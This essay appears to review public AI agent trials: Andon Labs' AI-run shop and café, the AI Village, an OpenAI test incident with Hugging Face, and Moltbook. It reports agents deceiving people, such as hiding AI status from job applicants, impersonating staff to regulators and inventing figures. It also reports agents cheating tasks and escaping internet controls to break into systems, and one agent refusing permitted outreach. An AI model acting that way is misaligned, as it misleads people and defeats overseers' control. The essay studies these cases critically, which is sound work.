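FlowingData's writer assumed that Anthropic had known what would happen in the newsroom, and found the story a little less amusing as a result. The suspicion is fair, because employees had been fooling Claudius for months and Anthropic invited the reporters specifically to find more faults. In Collins's terms, the newsroom was close to a demonstration because the organisers had good reason to expect the agent to fail, although they could not predict details such as the fish.

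The failure was also easy to like. Quoting Anthropic's account, the programmer Simon Willison asked who would not be tempted to trick a machine into giving away tungsten cubes. The failure also brought the organisers attention. Fortune's *We Let AI Run a Vending Machine for our Trip to Arizona* introduces a video about a machine that Andon Labs ran for one of the magazine's events. It says that Andon "gained notoriety" from the earlier machine, which went "hilariously off the rails". Andon later opened businesses to the public.

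Anthropic can reply that it published its own losses, described failures that outsiders would not have discovered, and gave the system to journalists whose article it could not edit. An ordinary advertisement would have left out the invented payment account and the imaginary meeting with security. The company also named its model's eagerness to please as a likely cause, which is a criticism of its own training methods.

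Both views can be correct. The admissions are useful evidence, but they did Anthropic very little harm. A failed snack fridge is insignificant beside the $350 billion valuation that Lewis-Kraus mentions, and few firms were choosing an AI supplier by how well it priced goods such as metal cubes. Evidence that an agent lies to customers would do more damage to a company that sells agents. All three examples of fabrication that Andon printed in August 2025 came from OpenAI's models, while the comic business blunders came from Claude. Andon gave no counts for each model, so readers cannot tell whether the examples were representative. Anthropic was Andon's customer, but Andon's later reports on Claude's deceptive behaviour in the simulation make deliberate favouritism less likely.

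No published survey seems to have measured how the shop or the newsroom affected anyone's beliefs. An incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, recorded the trials in *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025). Its AI-generated summary lists losses of over $1,000. Policymakers can consult the monitor, but the entry does not show that the story influenced them. Anthropic did notice that its own employees came to find an AI-run shop "surprisingly normal", and it suggested that somebody should study this change.

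## The AI-run shop in San Francisco and café in Stockholm

In April 2026 Andon Labs, the company behind the office vending machines, opened two businesses to the public, both run by AI agents. Andon Market sells books, candles, prints and games in the Cow Hollow district of San Francisco, and Andon Café serves coffee and sandwiches in Stockholm. Both have human staff, so the agents could make mistakes that an agent running a vending machine could not, such as losing the staff rota the day after opening or calling in a barista on his day off for a 5 a.m. delivery.

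### What the agents decided and what people did

The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes how Andon signed a three-year lease in San Francisco, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna, which runs on a Claude model, designed the brand, chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff.

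The café's agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and started with about $21,000. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona's instructions were to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details itself. Mona arranged the electricity and internet, obtained permits, opened accounts with wholesalers and hired two baristas. The café opened in mid-April. According to Business Today (2026), Mona wakes about every half hour to handle messages, so it is usually inactive when a customer walks in.

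People also did a good deal of the work behind the scenes. NBC News reports that Andon's founders and operations team built the shop's technical systems, opened Luna's bank and email accounts, and still approve significant purchases. Before the opening, they also gave Luna a list of priorities that included hiring someone to run the shop day to day. In its launch post, quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*, Andon gave Luna more credit, saying that the shop had human staff "because Luna knew that she needed them". Hanna Petersson of Andon similarly told Euronews (2026) that Mona "figured out that someone needed to make the coffee". Her claim is more plausible than the one about Luna, since Mona's reported instructions did not mention staff.

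Andon Labs is the legal employer of the shop's workers, and their pay is guaranteed. Fortune quotes the company as saying "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone" and adding "For now." The baristas presumably work for Andon too, since it operates the café and an AI agent cannot legally employ anyone.

The shop's lead clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist, in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to look for something in the back, because he would have to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna also keeps mistaking an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asking him to pick it up. He still called it a "decent manager" because it is flexible when staff need time off.

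### Hiring and ordering

Luna advertised the shop jobs online, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of five to fifteen minutes. The Next Web reports that it did not always disclose that it was an AI unless applicants asked. Luna explained that mentioning this in the advertisement "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". This is a clearer conduct failure than most of Claudius's false statements in Anthropic's office, because Luna gave a reason for leaving the fact out. Few facts matter more to an applicant than who the boss will be, although human recruiters also leave unattractive facts out of job advertisements. The café's advertisement seems to have been more open. Kajetan Grzelczak, one of the baristas, at first took it for a joke, partly because it appeared on 1 April, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee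 shop?*. He applied anyway and got the job after a half-hour interview.

Both agents bought far too much. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put the other 999 on the shop floor. Its candle order made the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon's account of the café, where Mona ordered 120 eggs although the kitchen had no stove. When the baristas objected, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 gloves and 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf that customers could see and called it the Hall of Shame.

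Hanna Petersson blamed the model's limited context window, because Mona forgets old orders once they fall outside it. This could explain why Mona sent ten orders to one supplier in 48 hours, but not why it tried to get eggs for a kitchen that could not cook them. A running list of past orders, like the stock list Claudius received in its second phase, would be an obvious fix for the forgetting. These blunders are therefore stronger evidence about the scaffolding around the model than about the model itself.

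A stranger incident attracted less attention. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. If Mona did this knowingly, it matters more than the glove incident, because a better memory would not stop an agent from signing other people's names. The wording of the emails and Mona's reasoning before it sent them would help show whether it meant to deceive anyone.

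The organisers were partly responsible for some failures. In June two researchers in digital psychiatry, John Torous and Jill Noorily, tried to buy two mugs at the San Francisco shop, where customers order from Luna through a blue telephone. Luna was offline, and the clerk wasn't allowed to take payment. They exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, during which it sent payment links that failed, and the mugs arrived broken. Luna was responsible for the confused emails, but any shop that doesn't let its clerk take payment will lose sales when its system goes down.

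### A booming café and a failing one

Within three days in May, two publications reached opposite verdicts on the café.

| | Landymore, 12 May | PYMNTS, 15 May |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict in the headline | The agent was driving the café out of business | Business had boomed |
| Main figures | Sales of $5,700, and over $16,000 of the $21,000 budget gone | Revenue of 44,000 kronor (about $4,660) in two weeks |
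| Where they came from | The Associated Press | A post by Andon Labs |

The figures are compatible. PYMNTS's headline relied on revenue, and a café can have good revenue while losing money on every cup. Landymore compared sales with all spending since the start, which would make almost any new café look like a failure in its first month. Judging whether the café was viable would require its sales, ingredient costs, wages and rent for the same month.

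Landymore mentioned Andon's hope that set-up costs explained the early losses, but blamed the shrinking budget on "buying needless supplies". Purchases of eggs and napkins are unlikely to explain it. PYMNTS reports that Mona's early list of tasks included a $13,000 deposit. If Mona paid it from the same budget, it accounts for about four-fifths of the $16,000, and Andon may eventually get it back.

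The boom is doubtful too. A customer paid Mona $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the revenue figure includes both deals, they make up over a quarter of it. A café without a famous AI manager might not have attracted either. Sales may also have slowed after the opening, since the total later reported by the Associated Press was only about $1,000 higher than the total for the first two weeks, though the two may not count the same things.

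The shop's finances are easier to follow, because monitors on the premises display its sales to the dollar. Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. After five months, an SFGate reporter quoted on Slashdot found that the original $100,000 had fallen to $60,000 and that sales were far below the cost of running the AI model. If the shop kept losing about $8,000 a month, the remaining money would last less than eight months, while the lease runs for three years. Some of the early spending was presumably on one-time purchases, so the monthly loss may shrink. Still, the monitors make it much harder for Andon to exaggerate the shop's success.

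### The employee who was late for 17 shifts

In August 2026 one of the shop's employees lost their job after arriving late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a staff handbook before hiring them. According to TechFeed's summary of an article in The Decoder, the handbook promised a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals in thirty days, and dismissal if the lateness continued. At that employee's rate, someone would typically reach three late arrivals after about four shifts. But the handbook was no longer in Luna's memory, and Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals and let the rest pass.

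*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes two problems besides lateness. The employee asked to buy snacks on the company card. Luna agreed and then reversed its decision, but the employee bought them anyway. On another occasion, Luna told the employee to "STOP" when they were about to leave the shop unattended.

Luna had given informal warnings and arranged extra training, but it did not consider dismissal until Andon's staff asked it to search its memory for its own rules and then judge whether the employee was still a good fit. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* adds that Luna at first recommended a formal warning. Andon's staff told it that the employee had already received warnings, and after further prompting it agreed to dismissal. People at Andon reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, because Luna thought a person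 should deliver the news in conversation.

Andon announced the firing as the first it knew of by an AI boss. In the announcement, quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), the company also admitted that it "had to remind her to act". The reminder alone does not refute the claim. Human managers also overlook problems until the personnel department asks about them, and they often need approval to dismiss somebody, but people still say the manager fired the employee.

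Luna's change from a warning to dismissal is more damaging to Andon's claim. Its first answer would have left the employee in the job, and it changed that answer while its owners were pressing the question. Claude models had already given in to office customers who pressed for discounts. That tendency might lead a model to treat repeated questions about an employee's fitness as a hint about the answer its owners wanted. It would be more accurate to say that Andon dismissed an employee after its AI manager recommended doing so, following several prompts.

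Whether this was a first also depends on what counts as an AI boss. Ride-hailing companies had used software for years to help decide which drivers to remove from their apps. Scottish Legal News makes the narrower claim that this was the first known case of a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, deciding to dismiss someone.

The episode does support the modest claim that at least one current model will recommend dismissing a person when somebody gives it the person's attendance record and asks. Andon wrote that it had not been sure of this beforehand. Researchers could test the claim much better in a staged trial by giving a model the same record several hundred times, sometimes with a neutral question and sometimes with a leading one, and counting the recommendations to dismiss. They would also have to name the model they used. Accounts of the shop disagree about its model,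 with The Next Web naming Claude Sonnet 4.6 and TechFeed naming Claude Opus 4.8.

Luna was too lenient with the employee, despite headlines about a real-life Terminator that suggest a ruthless machine. The Next Web quotes Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson as saying that a human boss would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner. Luna was also hasty in choosing a replacement, recommending a candidate who had missed their first interview. Petersson was more worried about the future, telling the magazine Inc. that developers increasingly train models to be "more ruthless and follow goals". He may be right, but Luna's behaviour is not evidence for it.

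The few workers whose views have been reported disagree about working for an AI. One said in Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) that it was the easiest job he had ever had, under a manager he called "a damn near non-entity". He was more concerned about Luna's inability to make the shop profitable than about the dismissal. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that others found working under an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting".

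### A shop as an advertisement

Barmann, who writes for the San Francisco news site SFist, wrote that the shop had "no clear purpose" other than to market Andon, and conceded that he was helping by writing about it. The shop's publicity is consistent with his view. A chalkboard outside reads "First AI run store!!!", and Andon Market's home page lists coverage by *The New York Times*, *USA Today* and NBC News. The page also calls Luna the shop's owner, although Andon holds the lease and employs the staff.

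The blue telephone also fits the charge of marketing. The SFGate reporter had to order a soft drink through it while the clerk stood by, and found this slower than buying from a person. The phone makes little sense as a way to sell drinks, but it is a good way to display the AI, which a customer who simply paid the clerk might not notice.

Thirteen days after the opening, Andon Market responded to the accusation on its website with *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name. The post conceded that curiosity was bringing in some customers but argued that novelty could not sustain a three-year lease. It added, "If people only care because I'm AI, I've failed." By that standard, the shop was doing badly in September, when the SFGate reporter found it empty on a sunny weekday afternoon. IEEE Spectrum's reporter saw two customers in about an hour, and neither bought anything.

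Readers of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, had asked for logs showing which decisions the AI made and which people made. The post gave examples of decisions no human had approved in advance, such as ordering tinned seafood and greeting cards. A complete log would have been much better evidence and would have let outsiders judge how much work Andon's staff were doing.

In September 2026 Andon began taking sign-ups for a preview of Pion, the platform behind its AI-run businesses, which it describes as an agent "designed to run any company fully autonomously". Andon said that other people could use Pion to run many more experiments than it could run itself, which may be true. But the shop now also advertises a product, so the direction of any bias is harder to guess. Andon benefits from interesting failures because it tests AI for safety, but it also needs its platform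 to look competent. An AI that takes charge of staff but needs help from specialists is good publicity for both the safety testing and the platform.

Andon's publicity also conflicts with its safeguards. *Andon Labs*, the company's profile on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, advertises organisations "without humans in the loop" and calls the safety such humans provide "a mirage". Yet to reassure the public about the shop's staff, Andon points to human review and legal protections. People reviewed the dismissal, and according to The Next Web, Petersson said the company would step in if a decision were illegal or unethical.

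The founders give a serious reason for running the shop in response to the charge that it is only a stunt. Hanna Petersson said Andon wanted to see what ethical questions arise when an AI employs people, before this becomes normal. In Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, Lukas Petersson complains that the document Anthropic wrote to guide Claude's conduct doesn't cover AIs as employers. He wants the public to consider the issue while people can still decide what to do about it.

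The shop has produced at least one useful example, even if Andon also enjoyed the publicity. After Luna detected an employee using a phone during a quiet hour in still images from a security camera, it added stricter phone rules to the handbook. Claw Times, which credits NBC News, quotes Petersson as saying "it feels dystopian". A committee drafting rules for AI managers might not have thought to ask whether an agent should be allowed to watch staff on camera and write new rules based on the images.

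It is less clear whether the public has considered the question as Petersson hoped. The OECD's incident monitor has entries for both the shop's opening weeks and the dismissal, but coverage does not show what people believe. The best-documented change of mind is at Andon itself, which wrote that the dismissal had "updated our understanding of AI". Grzelczak also drew a conclusion from working at the café, telling the Associated Press that workers like him were "pretty much safe" and that middle managers should worry instead.

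### Costs to people outside the trial

The trials also affected people who, unlike Andon and its staff, had not chosen to take part. When Mona made a mistake with an order, it often sent the supplier several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel the order. It also applied to the Swedish police for a permit to put tables outside, and enclosed a sketch of the street, which it had never seen. The police sent the application back for revision.

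Willison, who had enjoyed the story of the tungsten cubes, objected that it was unethical to run experiments that "affect real-world systems and steal time from people". He proposed requiring Andon's own staff to approve any outgoing action that affects someone else.

Andon's safeguards do not meet this objection. Guaranteed pay protects its employees and approval of significant purchases protects its money, but neither prevents a supplier from receiving a series of panicked emails about a small order. Andon's promise to overrule illegal or unethical decisions comes closer to meeting it, but that works only if somebody sees the decision in time, and Mona's emails in other people's names reached the regulators.

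The burden on suppliers and police was small compared with the risk to pedestrians when companies test driverless cars. New café owners also send confused orders and bad drawings, and the police did not have to treat Mona's application differently. But a café owner usually learns from the embarrassment, while Mona could lose track of an order once it dropped out of the model's context window. Andon also got the data and publicity, while the suppliers did some of the work of correcting Mona's mistakes.

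Willison's rule would make the trials less realistic. If a person corrected every email, nobody would find out how suppliers respond to an agent's mistakes. Andon could still record each message the agent drafted, which would preserve most of the evidence about the agent itself. Andon could also apply the rule only to public authorities and people who have not agreed to take part, and ask its regular suppliers for consent.

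Consent does not resolve every concern about the staff either. PYMNTS reports that Mona managed the baristas over Slack around the clock, and Nova News reports that Grzelczak was paid well but raises the issue of his right to disconnect from work. A painter who worked on the San Francisco shop complained angrily of "AI experiments that ultimately serve only themselves", but finished the job. If Pion attracts many users, each new business will contact its own suppliers, officials and tradespeople. Some business owners may have no safety researchers reading the messages, and less reason than Andon to publish the mistakes.

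## The AI Village

AI Digest, a project of the American nonprofit Sage, has run the AI Village every weekday since 1 April 2025. It gives AI models from several companies their own computers, a shared group chat and an open-ended goal, such as reducing global poverty. Anyone can watch the agents live on its website or replay what they did on earlier days. The Village publishes far more of its records than Andon Labs, which gave a few examples to readers who asked for a complete log of its San Francisco shop.

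*How the AI Village works* (Binksmith, 2026) describes how each agent runs. The agent reads a description of its situation, its own notes and the latest messages. It then takes one action, such as a click or a message to the group, and receives a new screenshot. After about 40 actions it writes down what it chooses to remember and starts a fresh session. It keeps its notes from one goal to the next. Binksmith's team usually sets a new goal on Monday and sends one to four other messages during the week. These appear in the chat, so readers can see when staff stepped in, which they could not see with Anthropic's office shop. The Village started with four agents running for two hours a day. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, found 27 agents running for eight hours a day in 2026.

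The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggested the AI Village to Sage in August 2024. In *My pitch for the AI Village*, written after the project's first 64 days, he announced a $100,000 gift and called the Village a "qualitative benchmark" for what agents can do and tend to do in the real world. He compared it to looking at pictures that successive versions of an image generator made from the same prompt, which tell most people more than a table of scores. He also expected the Village to go viral repeatedly, which would educate the public. But he thought the publicity might also add to AI hype, help developers find weaknesses to fix, or make people think agents too adorable to worry about.

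The organisers have said that they mainly want to inform people in technology policy, influential commentators and staff at AI companies, without campaigning for any particular policy. One advocate who briefs policymakers doubted that charity drives would help them understand the dangers of AI, and preferred frightening demonstrations. AI Digest's front page, *Interactive AI explainers*, lists readers at OpenAI, the US Department of Energy and Britain's technology ministry, but not what they learned. Evidence about the wider public is informal. Kokotajlo reports Shoshannah Tekofsky of AI Digest as saying that people with no interest in AI most often responded that the Village made AI feel real.

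### What the agents achieved in 2025

Between April and December 2025 the Village gave 16 goals to 19 models. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, lists the main results:

| Goal | Result |
|---|---|
| Raise money for charity | About $2,000 |
| Organise an event | 23 people came to a park in San Francisco |
| Sell merchandise | About $200 |
| Run an experiment on people | 39 participants |
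| Write blogs | 98 subscribers in a week for the most popular |

People helped with several of these. During the fundraiser and the event, any viewer could write in the agents' chat, and viewers gave advice, sent the agents on errands and sometimes trolled them. Tekofsky writes that the agents earned the $200 after the organisers had closed the chat to viewers, but says in the same review that it closed halfway through the sales contest. Some of the customers were also viewers, so the sales show that agents can set up a shop and sell to an existing audience, but not that they can find customers by themselves.

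Tekofsky's *Research Robots* (October 2025) describes an experiment in which AI agents tried to test how far people trust recommendations from AI. One agent proposed 90 experimental conditions, and another planned sessions in rooms that did not exist. Staff stepped in because the agents were about to promise participants money, confidentiality and ethics approval that they could not provide. Staff also suggested recruiting by Twitter and email, which worked better than the agents' other attempts. But the agents never assigned anyone to a condition, so the answers could not show what effect the conditions had.

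*Research Robots* makes fun of a survey question about the last digit of the participant's birth year. According to AI Digest's summary of the logs, the agents had intended to use that digit to assign people at random to 18 conditions, but forgot to build the step that did so. The question itself was sensible. The agents had wanted 126 participants but got 39, which would have left about two in each condition even if the assignment had worked.

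### Telling lies from mistakes

In the autumn of 2025, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists to promote a benefits eligibility checker and a daily word puzzle. Most of the emails contained false statements. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen messages arrived. *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, a study by Tekofsky published on 21 November, examined how the false statements arose. Tekofsky compared the emails with what had happened, then looked for an intention to deceive in the agents' notes and chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts.

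Only the anti-poverty charity Heifer International answered, and it declined the benefits tool twice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal meant Heifer had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" it. The agents exaggerated the claim as they repeated it, until Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. Opus's notes contained the refusal it had received from Heifer next to Sonnet's claim that the charity had endorsed the tool. Tekofsky found no plan to lie and thought Opus held two contradictory beliefs without noticing.

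Sonnet's misreading of the refusal looks like a competence failure. The later emails are harder to excuse, because Opus had the correct information each time it wrote one. Another agent invented user numbers for the puzzle. It gave a motive in its reasoning, that such figures would demonstrate relevance, but never wrote that they were false. Searching for a stated intention to deceive therefore finds the clearest lies but misses cases like these.

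Tekofsky reported in November that nobody had noticed an agent writing that it would lie and then doing so. The team then searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases, including fake web addresses and reports of actions the agents had never taken. Some may date from after the November study, since new models had joined. Even so, the organisers had been watching the agents for months, and their earlier impression was a poor guide to what the logs contained.

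The search found 64 cases in 109,000 summaries, or about one in 1,700. This is not the rate at which agents lie, because much of an agent's reasoning is about matters such as which button to press, where it has nothing to lie about. A more useful rate would be the share of agents' reports to people that the agents had reason to know were false. Tekofsky also doesn't estimate how many cases the search missed.

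Comparisons between models need similar caution. Tekofsky tentatively named Gemini 2.5 Pro the most honest agent, partly because all seven of its emails were truthful. Even if the emails were independent, seven truthful ones would be compatible with a false-email rate as high as 35%. The Claude agents usually sent between five and ten emails about the puzzle before they started making things up, so Gemini may have stopped before reaching that point.

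### Christmas emails to strangers

On 22 December 2025 the organisers asked the agents to do random acts of kindness. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to programmers and teachers. One reached Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, on Christmas Day. Pike wrote an obscene public reply and said he could not remember the last time he had been so angry. Rich Hickey, who created the language Clojure, got a similar message and mocked it in *Thanks AI!* as "the best wishes of an idiot robot". Kokotajlo had hoped the Village would go viral, though presumably not through complaints, and the story spread to the technology press, including Gizmodo's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited Act of Kindness*.

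The programmer Simon Willison used the Village's logs to find out what had happened. His *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 took Pike's address from the public record of a change to Go's code. It spent about six minutes working out how to fill in and send the email, recorded the act as complete and began looking for its next recipient. The logs show that the organisers set a vague goal and supplied an email account, and that the agent chose both the act and the recipient. Published stories about agents seldom show where the behaviour came from in this way.

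Willison thought the November study missed the point by concentrating on errors in the emails. He objected to agents emailing strangers at all without a person's approval. He also noticed that some readers blamed Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the experiment, because the emails carried its model's name.

Binksmith replied that the agents had only recently begun to email many people, and that the team had now told them to stop sending unsolicited messages. He conceded that the team should probably have done this during the poverty goal. By the time Pike got his email, AI Digest's own study of the earlier emails had been public for almost five weeks. The organisers later added a tool that agents must use to ask permission before contacting people or posting on websites meant for people. Staff approve a message only if it offers substantial value to the recipient.

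This is close to the human review that Willison wanted, but it depends on the agents using the tool. As he pointed out, an agent with a browser could open another email account. By the summer of 2026, some agents were instead too reluctant to contact people. One running on GPT-5.6 had a goal that required outreach but filled its notes with its own rules against bothering anyone.

### Better models and a worse fundraiser

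The second charity drive began on the Village's first anniversary in April 2026, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 appealed on an online forum for donations to Doctors Without Borders. The organisers aimed to run newer models for about as many hours as in 2025. The new agents built several websites, a quiz and a promotional video, but raised only $510, about a quarter of the earlier total.

In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) rejects the idea that the agents had become worse. Most of the 2025 donors were Village viewers. Fewer people followed the second drive, partly because viewers could no longer join the chat and partly because AI agents had become ordinary. By then, the agents also had rules against approaching strangers.

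This is convincing, but it weakens the first result too. If viewers' enthusiasm produced most of the $2,000, that sum is a poor measure of the agents' ability to raise money. Their choices are better evidence. They did most of their promotion on sites for other AI agents, which were unlikely to donate. On one small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. Kozobarich adds that the agents put more work into proving that their donation links were genuine than into reaching people who might use them. The rules partly explain this, since the agents could contact other AIs freely, but they don't explain why the agents kept promoting the appeal to an audience with no money.

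### What the logs add

Since June 2026 researchers have been able to obtain more than a year of the agents' logs. Outsiders can use them to check the organisers' stories, as Willison did, and to look for cases the organisers missed. In 2025, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro published a "plea for help" in which it described itself as trapped. The logs show that it kept missing the buttons it was trying to click and blamed the computer. Someone who read only the plea might take it for evidence of suffering or of a wish to escape.

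*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The paper criticizes the ape researchers for relying too much on anecdotes and attributing human traits to the animals. The Village's posts encourage the same mistake by describing agents as tortured artists or conspiracy theorists. The style is mostly a joke and helps attract readers, but most people will see the posts and not the logs.

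Publishing everything does not ensure that anyone reads it, and Binksmith admits that the team itself misses a great deal. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) recommends releasing logs and recording every human intervention, but warns that the logs of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Tekofsky is a co-author, so the paper is not an independent endorsement of the Village. It does acknowledge that such trials cannot rank models, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents.

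This problem is severe in the Village because it normally runs one copy of each model with one set of memories. Gemini had recorded its early clicking errors as faults in the computer, which may have led it to see faults everywhere afterwards. A fresh copy might have behaved differently. To check whether the Village's own tools were holding the agents back, the organisers ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 with different scaffolding for four months and noticed no major difference in ability. That makes the tools a less likely cause of poor results, though the comparison covered only two agents and no one measured the difference precisely.

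People could still reach the agents after the chat closed. *The best lack all conviction*, an outsider's reconstruction of a day in November 2025, describes a stranger sending Claude Opus 4.5 a cryptic private message through its blog. The agents also read websites and receive email, so a researcher has to look for outside influences before attributing an agent's odd behavior to the model.

### The Hugging Face comparison

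In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI and two independent research groups published reports on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to work separately but left one another notes on an improvised message board, divided up the work and looked for ways to cheat on the test. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

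AI Digest responded with *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*, which argues that many of the surprises had been visible in the Village for some time. The two settings were very different:

| | OpenAI's tests | AI Village |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | About 1,200 copies of two models | One copy each of 27 models |
| Contact with other agents | Mostly not intended | Shared chat |
| Internet access | Not intended | Provided |
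| Safeguards against hacking | Sometimes off | Always on |
| Asking a person for help | No instructions for doing so | Address in every agent's prompt |

Some of the similarities are real, and AI Digest had published several of them before July. Its review of 2025 described an agent that invented a list of 93 contacts and convinced all the others that it existed, wasting more than eight hours of their time. It also reported that the only checkmates in a chess tournament came from agents that had secretly or openly used a chess program instead of choosing their own moves. A comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mentioned Village agents that marked tasks in a hacking exercise as complete without doing them. A careful reader could have learned from these cases that agents cheat and accept false claims from one another.

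Other parallels are weak. AI Digest illustrates how conflicting goals can lead to misbehaviour with an agent that refused to play the saboteur in a game because it might be voted out. This bears little resemblance to breaking into another company's computers. In March, Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* had reported that only two models deceived the others in that game, which might have reassured readers more than it worried them.

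The most important difference is in how the agents responded to impossible tasks. OpenAI found that its agents seldom gave up on them, and that some tried increasingly risky methods instead. About 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board during the incident had never been solved by any of its models. When Village agents were asked to reduce global poverty as much as they could, which AI Digest counts as an impossible task, they did nothing desperate. AI Digest suggests that this is because nobody rewards or selects them for success. Someone who used the Village to predict what would happen in OpenAI's tests would have underestimated one of the main causes of the incident. Safeguards probably mattered too, since OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold.

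AI Digest admits that it chose its examples with hindsight. Its logs are so large that a search would probably find behaviour resembling almost any incident. A fairer test would be to show logs from before July to people who had not heard of the incident, ask them to predict what agents would do under OpenAI's conditions, and compare their forecasts with those of people who had not seen the logs.

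People also disagree about what there was to predict. Rao's *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident* describes one camp that sees the beginnings of a machine society and another that sees an ordinary security failure, with weak isolation and exposed passwords. If the second camp is right, the useful warning would have come from inspecting OpenAI's systems, and watching the Village could not have replaced that.

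OpenAI had a more specific warning than anything it could have learned from the Village. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant these findings were. AI Digest had made a smaller mistake of the same kind when it published its study of the 300 emails but still let the agents write to strangers.

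A public trial can provide a warning that is easier to act on. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable intervention, but it made up a phone number for Apple's review. They told Apple four weeks before publishing the result, and warned that app stores should prepare for agents to submit large amounts of spam.

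## Moltbook, a laboratory study and a simulated society

When agents in the AI Village emailed strangers at Christmas, readers could check the logs to see which choices were the agents' and which were the organisers'. Visitors to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, had no such record. Its agents seemed to found a religion and plot against humanity, but their owners may have told them to. Two other projects from the same year are useful comparisons. Researchers spent two weeks trying to break live agents in a laboratory, and a company left agents to run simulated towns, where some committed arson.

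### How agents joined Moltbook

Moltbook looked like the discussion site Reddit, except that only AI agents were supposed to post and people could only watch. The agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that can connect an AI model to its owner's files, passwords and online accounts. A person had to install the agent, register it and give it instructions, including a file describing its personality. After that, the agent could run on a timer. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), it woke every four hours or more, read recent posts, decided whether to write anything and went dormant again. Moltbook also suggested topics, such as life as an agent, and the owner could tell the agent what to post at any time.

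More than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Some discussed their own consciousness. Others announced a religion called Crustafarianism, with 63 seats for prophets, or declared humanity obsolete. Posts that called for a secret language or for encrypted channels closed to people caused particular alarm. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a science website's headline that the network threatened a "total purge" of humanity.

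Some well-informed people were impressed too. Elon Musk saw "the very early stages of the singularity". Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called Moltbook "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. In *Into the mist*, Jack Clark of Anthropic compared it to a "wright brothers demo". The blogger Scott Alexander collected favourite posts in *Best Of Moltbook* on Astral Codex Ten and found the agents "surprisingly thoughtful and emotional".

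### Owners, fakes and puppets

The doubts began when researchers at Wiz found Moltbook's database open to anyone on the internet, as the company reports in *Hacking Moltbook*. The 1.5 million agents then registered belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. Moltbook did not check whether a poster was an AI, so a person could post as an agent. Outsiders could also edit existing posts. Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

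This finding rules out the idea that Moltbook had 1.5 million independent members, but bots may still have written the posts. Somebody who owned 88 agents might have let them all run without directing them. The average may also be misleading, because anyone could use a short program to register huge numbers of agents, and a few people may have owned most of them.

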